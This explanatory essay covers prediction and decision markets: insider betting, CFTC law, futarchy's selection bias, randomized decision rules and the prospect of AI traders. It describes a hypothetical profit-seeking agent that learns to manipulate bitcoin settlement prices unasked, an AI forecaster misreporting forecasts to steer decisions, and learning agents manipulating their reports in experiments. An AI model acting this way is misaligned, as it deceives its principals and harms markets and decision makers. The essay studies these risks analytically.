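Some traders know the outcome because they help bring it about. Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US Army special forces soldier, allegedly used classified information to bet on the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Fortune (2026) reports that he placed 13 bets on Polymarket that the United States would invade or that Maduro would be captured by a January deadline, and that the Justice Department puts his winnings at $409,881.

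The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit* lists charges including theft of nonpublic government information, commodities fraud and wire fraud. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator that oversees Kalshi, also brought its first insider-trading charges over event contracts in the case, according to Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026). Van Dyke pleaded not guilty. Cohen's *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster* (2026) reported that his trial was due to open on December 7.

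Hanson thinks insiders make prices more accurate. If a market is meant to find out what will happen, the people who already know are its most useful traders. A contract on Maduro's capture would have been a better forecast if many soldiers had traded on what they knew.

It would also have warned Maduro. The public benefits from accurate prices only when the information should be public, but a bet rewards a leak either way. The bettor doesn't suffer most of the harm, which here could have included the deaths of other soldiers.

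Insiders can also discourage other informed traders from trading. In the earlier market-maker example, one trader in five knew the outcome, and the market maker bought at 40 cents and sold at 60. If two in five know it, the market maker has to buy at 30 and sell at 70 to break even. An analyst who thinks the contract is worth 65 cents would have bought at 60 but won't buy at 70. Whether insiders make prices more accurate overall therefore depends on how often they trade and how much research they discourage.

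The stronger objection is that bets can give people a reason to change events. In October 2025, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended an earnings call by reading out words that people had bet on him saying. This was apparently a joke, but a speaker could secretly buy 20,000 contracts on an unlikely word at 5 cents each. Saying the word would turn $1,000 into $20,000. If the purchases had raised the price to 95 cents by the time of the speech, a study of accuracy would count it as an excellent forecast. Good calibration therefore can't show that traders predicted events without causing them. (A trader in a decision market might also profit by steering the decision itself.)

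### What US law requires

US law does not forbid all trading on private information. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* explains that the CFTC treats insider trading as misappropriation, the use of confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. Jones, the disgruntled junior employee in Hanson's example who doubts the chief executive, could break this rule if his bet relied on his employer's confidential records. But if the company itself tells an AI agent to trade on its own sales figures, it isn't obviously breaching a duty to anyone, although a contract with a customer or the exchange's rules might forbid the trade. Haque (2026) argues in *Don't mention the rules* that the CFTC needs to redefine insider trading before it can regulate these markets effectively.

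The Van Dyke case may clarify how far existing law reaches. Tupikova (2026), in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*, reports that the court left it to the trial to settle whether his contracts were "swaps". Swaps are a class of financial contract covered by the commodities law, so the answer could affect the fraud charge.

The law also requires exchanges registered with the CFTC to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation." In a March 2026 advisory quoted by InGame, CFTC staff warned that some kinds of event contract carry a heightened risk of manipulation. National Law Review lists player injuries, referees' calls and other outcomes that one person or a small group can control. It adds that exchanges must also watch trading in real time and be able to prevent manipulation. *CFTC warns prediction market exchanges on 'mention markets'*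 (Randall, 2026) reports that in September the CFTC said contracts on a person's words or attendance would face closer scrutiny before an exchange could list them.

Dai and colleagues argue that contracts on asset prices raise the same concern. Their results suggest that a regulator should look at a contract's settlement rule as well as what the contract is about. Bitcoin is one of the most heavily traded assets, yet a contract on its price at a single instant seems to have been easy to manipulate.

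The CFTC has a separate power to block contracts involving war, terrorism or assassination if it finds them contrary to the public interest. In June, the CFTC (2026) proposed changes to how it makes that decision, including a rule on when a contract "involves" such an activity.

### Catching manipulators with software

The CFTC's chairman, Selig (2026), promised in testimony to Congress in April to find anyone who engages in fraud, manipulation or insider trading. In 2025 the agency adopted surveillance software from Nasdaq that raises automated alerts. Some surveillance doesn't need advanced AI. For example, a short program could calculate Dai and colleagues' measure of last-second trading for every five-minute contract.

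Linking the bitcoin trades to the person who holds the contract is harder. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, reports that a new CFTC rule requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, with new reporting starting January 29, 2027. The rule will help with registered exchanges, but investigators would also need records from wherever the bitcoin was traded.

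AI could help more with detecting insiders, for example by comparing when bets were placed with when officials learned of a plan. It would also produce false alarms, because a language model that is first to read an obscure document can trade just like a soldier who has secret information.

### An agent told only to make money

Suppose someone gives a learning program access to both Polymarket and Binance and tells it only to maximize profit. It buys some Up contracts, happens to buy bitcoin just before the close, and earns more than usual, so it tries the combination again. Before long it pushes bitcoin's price whenever the contract is undecided, although its owner never asked for this and the program has no concept of manipulation.

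Rules based on intent are hard to apply here. To prove price manipulation, the CFTC has traditionally had to show that a trader could move a price, caused an artificial price and specifically intended to cause it. This is difficult even with human traders. In 2018, a federal judge in New York rejected the agency's case against the trading firm DRW, which had placed many bids during the period that set a contract's settlement price. The judge accepted that the firm had bid what it thought the contract was worth.

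Software can't be charged with a crime, so a prosecutor would have to show what its owner or developer intended. An instruction to make money is weak evidence of a plan to manipulate prices, but later records could be stronger evidence. For example, the owner would find it hard to claim ignorance if their accounts showed that nearly all the profit came from bitcoin purchases that the program reversed seconds later. A language-model agent's written plans could also be evidence if the owner read them, though such plans are an unreliable guide to why a model acts.

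A trader can break some rules without having a specific plan. The CFTC's general rule against fraud and deception, Regulation 180.1, also covers reckless conduct, which might include running an untested agent with no limits. But a prosecutor would still have to show deception, and buying bitcoin openly at the market price may not be deceptive. Another rule forbids reckless disregard for orderly trading during a market's closing period. That describes the last-second push well, but the rule applies to trading on registered exchanges, and these pushes took place on the bitcoin market.

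Courts have had little chance to apply these rules to autonomous agents. Lawmakers could hold owners responsible for their agents' trades regardless of the owners' intent, which would give owners a reason to test agents first. Lawmakers would then have to decide how to treat an owner whose agent moved a settlement price by accident, since any large order near the close might do so. For contracts that settle on a price, exchanges can avoid much of the problem by using the average price over a period. Pushing the price near the close is then no longer profitable, so an agent that learns from its profits would not learn to repeat it.

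## Why is a price harder to trust when it drives the decision?

Accurate prices are enough for someone who only watches a market, but someone who acts on them also needs to know what the action itself would change, and must account for traders who will try to predict or steer the choice. Prices can therefore be inadequate for making a decision even if every trader is well informed and nobody can rig the outcome or the settlement.

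### A launch that seems to add value

Suppose a firm is equally likely to be strong or weak. It is worth 110 if strong and 90 if weak, and launching a new product would cost it 5 either way. The board knows which it is and will launch only if the firm is strong. Traders know all this except whether the firm is strong.

The price should be 105 in the market that counts only if the board launches, because a launch means the firm is strong. It should be 90 in the other market, because no launch means the firm is weak. Both prices are correct forecasts, but the difference between them makes launching seem to add 15 to the firm's value, when it actually lowers it by 5. If the board ignored what it knew, the firm would be worth 95 on average with a launch and 100 without one.

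The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that this problem defeats the idea of choosing by conditional contracts. These contracts estimate P(A|B), the chance of A in cases where B happens. A decision maker needs a different number, the chance of A if someone makes B happen, which statisticians write as P(A|do(B)). Dynomight compares this to research on vitamin D. People with high levels are only about 56 percent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomized trials suggest that taking the vitamin lowers the risk a little at most.

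The point is older than Dynomight's post. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made it in 2015 with an example about a presidential election, and Hanson says he discussed it in a talk in 1999. People dispute how often the problem matters and whether a better design can remove it.

### Letting the market decide

In the launch example, the problem arose because the board knew more than the traders. Dynomight uses an example with bent coins to argue that letting the prices make the choice instead wouldn't solve the problem.

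Suppose a coin is equally likely to have a 20 percent or a 60 percent chance of landing heads. A contract that pays $1 on heads is worth 40 cents. But if the seller first measures the coin and refunds everyone unless it favors heads, the contract is worth 60 cents, because the bet stands only for the better coin. A market that flips the coin only if the price ends above 50 cents has a similar effect, since other traders may learn which coin it is before trading ends.

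This can also rank two options in the wrong order. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The organizer will flip whichever coin has the higher price and cancel trades on the other. If traders expect to learn which way B lands before the market closes, they will pay almost a dollar for a contract on it, because either B always lands heads and the contract pays, or its price collapses and they get their money back.

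Manifold user Bolton Bailey set up this market and promised to reveal B's nature 24 hours before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, B's price quickly rose to about 90 percent.

The early price was a terrible estimate of B's 59 percent chance of heads, but the procedure still leads to good choices. If B is the heads coin, the market picks it and always gets heads. Otherwise, it picks A and gets heads 60 percent of the time. The overall chance of heads is about 84 percent, compared with 60 percent from always flipping A. The early price would mislead only someone who acted on it before the reveal.

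Dynomight therefore proposed a harder version, in which a random draw each day has a 1-in-30 chance of closing the market and a 1-in-30 chance of revealing what B is. The close and the reveal are equally likely to come first. A contract on B pays in 59 percent of cases, and the organizer refunds it in the 20.5 percent where the reveal comes first and shows tails, so it is worth 59/79.5, or about 74 cents. If the market closes before the reveal, the organizer flips B even though A is better.

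That mistake loses only one percentage point, but the loss could be much larger. If B had only a 45 percent chance of being the heads coin, the same arithmetic would give a price of 62 cents. Half of the time, the market would choose a 45 percent chance over a 60 percent one.

The Manifold newsletter objects that these set-ups are artificial, because real traders never know the odds exactly and real options seldom come with a scheduled release of new information. Traders do lack exact odds, but that doesn't remove the bias. The claim about scheduled information is doubtful, since a company deciding whether to buy a drug maker may well be waiting for trial results that could arrive before or after its deadline.

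### Hanson's answer

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the prices in both coin markets are badly biased. He blames the order of events, in which traders set a price, news arrives, and someone then uses that news to decide. If no news can arrive between the price and the decision, the decision reveals nothing that the price doesn't already reflect. For the market with a random closing date, he would open a new market just before each possible decision, with three options: flip A, flip B, or wait.

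He also wants people with the decision maker's information to trade. In the launch example, the directors' trades would reveal whether the firm is strong. Prices would then be 105 with a launch and 110 without one for a strong firm, or 85 and 90 for a weak firm, so either pair would show the true cost of launching, which is 5. But the directors would also have to let the prices decide whether the firm launches. If everyone knew that a strong firm would launch regardless, trades in the no-launch market would never count for a strong firm, and nobody could profit by moving that price from 90 to 110.

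The timing of the decision also has to be clear. *Decision Selection Bias*, another of Hanson's essays, recommends reading the prices over a short period known in advance, and paying traders more just before it begins so that they reveal what they know by then. But a short period makes the prices easier to manipulate. MetaDAO's three-day average makes a brief push on the price almost useless, but leaves plenty of time for news to arrive. A ten-minute window would let in less news and make the same push much more effective.

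A reader's comment below Dynomight's post offers another defense of the markets. A trader can safely overpay for an option that will probably lose, because she expects a refund. Once her own purchase might get the option chosen, she has to care about what would happen if it were. Prices for unlikely options may therefore be wrong while the market still picks the best one. This is a good answer when no more news is coming. It fails in the market with a random closing date, where traders overpay for B even though the organizer may flip it, because the chance of a refund after bad news is worth the risk.

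Hanson thinks bias is rarely large enough to reverse the market's advice. He drew diagrams in which traders know only roughly what a company would be worth with and without its chief executive, while the board knows exactly. One pattern made dismissal look worse than it was and reversed the advice, but most patterns did not reverse it. The diagrams can't show how rare such reversals are in practice, because that depends on what real boards know.

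### Deciding at random

If a coin toss decides whether the firm launches, traders can't infer from the launch whether the firm is strong. Hanson thinks a futarchy would lose too much by adopting policies at random, but much less by rejecting some at random. He suggests that it reject, at random, about 5 percent of the changes it would otherwise accept.

Whether this works depends on which trades count. The next table applies several versions to the launch example, where the true effect is −5.

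| Rule | Price with launch | Price without launch | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board launches only if the firm is strong | 105 | 90 | +15 |
| It also rejects 5% of launches at random | 105 | 91 | +14 |
| Same, but no-launch trades count only after a random rejection | 105 | 110 | −5 |
| A coin toss decides 5% of cases, and all trades count | 104.5 | 90.5 | +14 |
| Same, but trades count only if the coin toss decided | 95 | 100 | −5 |

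A little randomness therefore hardly helps if ordinary trades still count. In the fourth row, a coin toss would have to decide more than three-quarters of all cases before launching looked harmful. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, an essay attacking Hanson's proposal, argues more generally that tossing a coin in 5 percent of cases weakens the link between the firm's strength and the decision by only 5 percent.

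Counting only the random cases gives the right answer, but it means refunding nearly everyone. In the last row, each market counts in only 2.5 percent of cases, so a trade that would ordinarily be expected to earn $2 is expected to earn 5 cents.

The essay argues that this also invites people to buy influence. Suppose trades count only in the 1 percent of cases where a coin flip decides who gets a government contract, and in the other cases the government chooses the company with the higher market price 80 percent of the time. A bad contractor that keeps its own price high would win the contract because of that price in about 79 percent of all cases. It would risk its trading money only when it won the coin flip, which is 0.5 percent of all cases. It could therefore commit nearly 160 times the value of the contract to manipulation and still break even.

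That calculation assumes stakes stay the same when trades rarely count. If the sponsor multiplied them by 200, the contractor's expected loss and the reward for correcting its false price would both be the same as in an ordinary market. The remaining problem is who could afford such stakes.

### Can traders create the bias themselves?

The same essay claims that markets would produce misleading correlations even if prices alone determined the decision. Its main example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square, which would slightly reduce national welfare. If traders believe that the market would approve such waste only in good times, they will pay more for a contract that counts only if the bull is approved, and the higher price gets it approved. The market could also reject a useful bailout, because traders would take its approval as a sign that a crisis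 was coming.

This belief sustains itself only if a trader can learn something about the economy from approval that she can't already see in the prices. Traders who watch both prices until the moment of decision learn nothing new from approval, because they can already see the market's estimate of the economy and the decision follows mechanically from those prices. The essay's mathematical model assumes the link between approval and a good economy, without explaining its source, and calculates the damage. The argument is therefore strongest when information is still reaching prices at the close, the situation Hanson warns about.

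The essay cites evidence from markets that Ford ran for its employees in the 2000s to forecast whether customers would like a car feature if Ford tested it. Prices for unpopular features were much too high. The essay's tentative explanation is that traders thought any feature worth testing must have some merit. But Ford apparently never showed some of these features to customers and may have cancelled the trades on them. If so, traders had little to gain by pushing the low prices lower.

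### Profiting from cancelled trades

So far, we have assumed that traders bet honestly on whatever the contract rewards. But a trader can also change the decision to choose which of her bets will count.

Suppose a company will take whichever of two actions has the higher price, which estimates the action's chance of success. Action A is correctly priced at 0.60. Action B is priced at 0.30, but one trader knows it should be 0.50. If she moves B's price to 0.50, the company still takes A, the exchange cancels all trades on B, and she earns nothing.

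Now suppose she moves B to 0.50 and also pushes A just below it. The company takes B. The exchange cancels her dishonest trade on A, which therefore costs her nothing. Under the logarithmic rule, her expected profit on B is

b × (0.5 × log(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.7)) = 0.087b

With b = 100, that is about $8.70. She had no stake in either action and earned the money by giving the company accurate information about B, but the company now has a 50 percent chance of success instead of 60.

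Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy for every trader, even if traders think only about their current trade. Chen, Kash and colleagues explain in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a trader may lie because she wants the decision maker to choose the action whose forecast she improved the most, however bad that action is.

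But she has to trade last. If another trader sees A just below 0.50 and knows it should be 0.60, he can restore the price and expect to earn about $2 at her expense, because the company will now take A and those trades will count. She would then want to push A down again. Her potential gain is larger than his, so the outcome may depend on who places the final order.

*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* notes that this kind of manipulation costs nothing afterward if it succeeds, because the exchange cancels the trades used to carry it out. Traders in an ordinary prediction market can profit by betting against a false price, but in a conditional decision market the exchange cancels their bets too if the false price changes the decision.

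Traders with a stake in the decision are even harder to keep honest. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) show that no payment scheme can guarantee truthful reports from them. The decision maker can reduce the damage by paying more for accuracy or by giving the reports less influence over the choice, though less influence also makes the reports less useful.

### Giving every action a chance

Chen, Kash and colleagues show how to give traders who have no such stake an incentive to be honest. The decision maker must give every action some chance of being chosen, then divide each trader's score by the chosen action's probability. If an action with a 5 percent chance is chosen, each trader therefore gains or loses 20 times the usual amount.

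Suppose the company takes the higher-priced action 95 percent of the time and the other action 5 percent. If the trader honestly moves B to 0.50 and leaves A at 0.60, her trades on B count only 5 percent of the time but pay 20 times as much, so her expected profit is again $8.70. It would be the same if B had the higher price, so she no longer cares which action the company takes. Pushing A's price down would now cost her about $2 without any benefit.

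The larger payments also correct the selection problem if the decision depends only on the prices and the random draw. In the coin market, the 41 percent of cases where B turns out to be the tails coin would still count 5 percent of the time, at 20 times the stakes. That exactly makes up for the missing cases, so B is worth 59 cents again.

Chen, Kash and colleagues also prove that every rule needs the random draw. If two traders disagree only about what would happen under an action that the decision maker will never take, no outcome will show which of them is right, so no payment can reward one of them for saying what she believes. Dynomight proves a similar theorem about markets that cancel trades when the price ends below a threshold.

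To keep traders honest, the company must sometimes choose the option it believes is worse. If success is worth $1 million, taking B instead of A in 5 percent of cases costs an average of $5,000 per decision. A company comparing two package designs might accept that loss, but a health ministry could hardly accept a 5 percent chance of withdrawing a vaccine that market prices indicate is saving lives.

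Payments on the bad action get larger as the chance of choosing it falls. An operator who opens a market at 0.50 with b = 100 normally risks losing about $69. If the bad action has a 5 percent chance of being chosen, the possible loss on it rises to about $1,390, and at one in a thousand it rises to $69,300. The average payment stays the same, but the operator needs enough money to cover the worst case.

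Traders face the same problem. With a 5 percent chance that the company takes B, the trader who moved B's price from 0.30 to 0.50 would win about $1,020 if the company took B and succeeded, and lose about $670 if it took B and failed. Usually the company would take A, and she would get nothing for her information about B. A cautious trader might stay away, although she could reduce the risk by spreading her money over many such markets.

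Traders also have to believe that the decision maker will honor the random draw. Once the prices are in, the decision maker has an incentive to ignore an unlucky draw and take the better action. If traders expect that, they again have an incentive to steer the decision. Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager who must sometimes hire the slower of two developers, and call this "simply not credible behavior." A blockchain program could make the draw binding, but only for actions that the program can carry out.

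### Avoiding the random draw

A decision maker can ask one expert what to do instead of pooling forecasts. In a later journal article, Chen, Kash and colleagues show that payments can get a single expert to recommend the action the decision maker would prefer, without the decision maker having to choose actions at random. One simple method is to give the expert a share of the profit. But a single expert knows less than a market could, and several experts may give conflicting advice.

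Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, keep the group but have it forecast something other than the outcome of the decision. Suppose a company is choosing between two products and has privately run a small customer trial of one of them. Experts take turns forecasting the trial result, and the company pays each of them for improving the forecast. It then combines their final forecast with the trial result and picks a product. Because the payments depend only on the trial, no expert gains from steering the choice.

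If the company has no trial of its own, it can offer one expert a share of the profit in return for her honest private opinion, and have the others forecast that opinion. This works only if she doesn't collude with them. Either version rewards only knowledge that bears on the trial or the opinion. An engineer who knows that the product will break after two years would earn nothing by saying so if the trial lasted a week.

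### A warning that prevents the disaster

Feedback from the price to the decision makes the price harder to trust even when no trades are cancelled. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a bank fails this year. The bank has an 80 percent chance of failing if left alone and a 5 percent chance if the government rescues it. A regulator promises a rescue whenever the price is above 50 cents.

Traders who know these numbers won't keep the price at 80 cents, because the regulator would then rescue the bank and the contract would be worth only 5. They won't keep it at 5 cents either, because without a rescue the contract is worth 80. Any price above 50 cents is too high and any price below it is too low, so trading brings the price to about 50, where nobody is sure what the regulator will do. The contract for a bank with a 60 percent chance of failing would also trade at about 50 cents, so the regulator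 can't use the price to tell the two banks apart.

If the regulator uses its own judgment instead of a fixed threshold, a low price can mean either that the bank is sound or that it is in such obvious trouble that everyone expects a rescue. A regulator that also sends examiners into the bank can distinguish the two cases, but the price then adds less to what the regulator already knows.

In a 2012 review of research on this kind of feedback, Philip Bond, Alex Edmans and Itay Goldstein distinguish how well a price forecasts a firm's value from how well it reveals what a decision maker needs to know. A contract that pays $1 if a struggling bank fails might trade at 5 cents because the government is certain to rescue the bank. That price is an excellent forecast, but it doesn't warn the government that the bank needs rescuing. If the contract instead traded at 80 cents and that price prompted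 a successful rescue, the warning would have been useful, but the price would get a Brier score of 0.64, far worse than the 0.25 for a guess of 50 percent. Records of accuracy are therefore a poor guide to the quality of prices that people act on.

The price could stay at 80 cents if the contract were on whether the bank would fail without a rescue, with everyone refunded if a rescue took place. But then traders whose warning led to a rescue would earn nothing. Suppose the price starts at 20 cents in an LMSR market with b = 100, and a trader believes the chance of failure is 80%. If she pushes the price to 80 cents, she triggers the rescue and gets a refund. If she stops at 49 cents, the regulator does nothing, and her expected profit is about $63. She does best by keeping the price just below the level that would trigger a rescue.

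Fixing this by randomizing the decision would require the regulator to let some banks fail that it could have saved, and to pay traders enormous sums each time it let one fail.

### What better traders would change

Capable AI traders would help most by making Hanson's remedies easier to carry out. His plan for an uncertain deadline needs a new market before each possible decision, and few people would bother to trade in all of them, but AI agents that are cheap to run might. They could also get news into prices within seconds, so less of it would be missing from the price when the decision is made.

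Better forecasting wouldn't remove selection bias, because the bias doesn't come from traders' ignorance. In the launch example, the board needs to know the firm's value with a launch, which is 95. A trader who used that figure would lose money by selling contracts at 95 that turned out to be worth 105. Better traders would bring the prices to 105 and 90 more reliably, and the misleading gap of 15 would look more trustworthy.

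Software would probably also be better than people at exploiting cancelled trades. The manipulator has to compare two markets, work out which action she can profit from, and place the last order. A program can do this in a fraction of a second, and a learning program could find the scheme by trial and error. Proposers could also use software to search thousands of possible terms for the kind of loophole that *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* warns about.

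Replacing the market with a single AI forecaster doesn't avoid the problem. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers a model whose predictions can change the events it predicts. Asking it for a separate forecast for each possible action removes that influence, but a model that maximizes its score can then misreport some of the forecasts so that the decision maker picks an action whose result is easy to predict.

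### Tests with software agents

The closest experiments use simple learning programs. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022), a decision maker chooses between two urns and wants a red one. Two-thirds of the balls in a red urn are red, compared with one-third in a blue urn. Each program gets private information about the urns, adjusts the previous program's forecasts, and passes them on. The decision maker finds out the type of only the chosen urn and scores every program on its forecast for that urn. Over many rounds, the programs shift toward whatever behavior scores best.

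When the decision maker chose at random with scaled payments, the programs quickly learned to report accurately. Together they learned as efficiently as a single program that had all the information. When the decision maker always took the urn with the best forecast, the programs began to manipulate their reports, although nobody had programmed them to. The decisions were still often surprisingly good. Othman and Sandholm showed that traders can gain by misleading the decision maker, but not how often a group of competing traders will succeed.

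Wang and Pfeiffer later simulated their proxy method in a similar setting, with private signals that were right two-thirds of the time. The decision maker was also a learning program that had to learn how to turn the forecasts into a choice. The system performed almost as well as an ideal reasoner with access to every signal. But these programs only had to learn a few numerical weights for a fixed two-way choice, so their success is weak evidence of how well agents would do if they had to interpret news or guess one another's motives.

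Manifold has also hosted a decision market in which traders chose each move in a best-of-seven match of rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles. Tumbles fixed a move before each round's market opened and could bet in that market until 12 hours before it ended. The market won 4–3. Random moves would win such a match half the time, so the result is nearly worthless as evidence, as the site's newsletter more or less acknowledges. The newsletter doesn't say how much of the trading came from bots.

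There seems to be no published test of language-model agents in a decision market. Maresca gave ten GPT-5.2 agents private signals and had each make an investment decision after trading, but the market forecast a single event rather than the results of alternative actions. It is unknown whether such agents would discover the trick with cancelled trades, or use it if they did.
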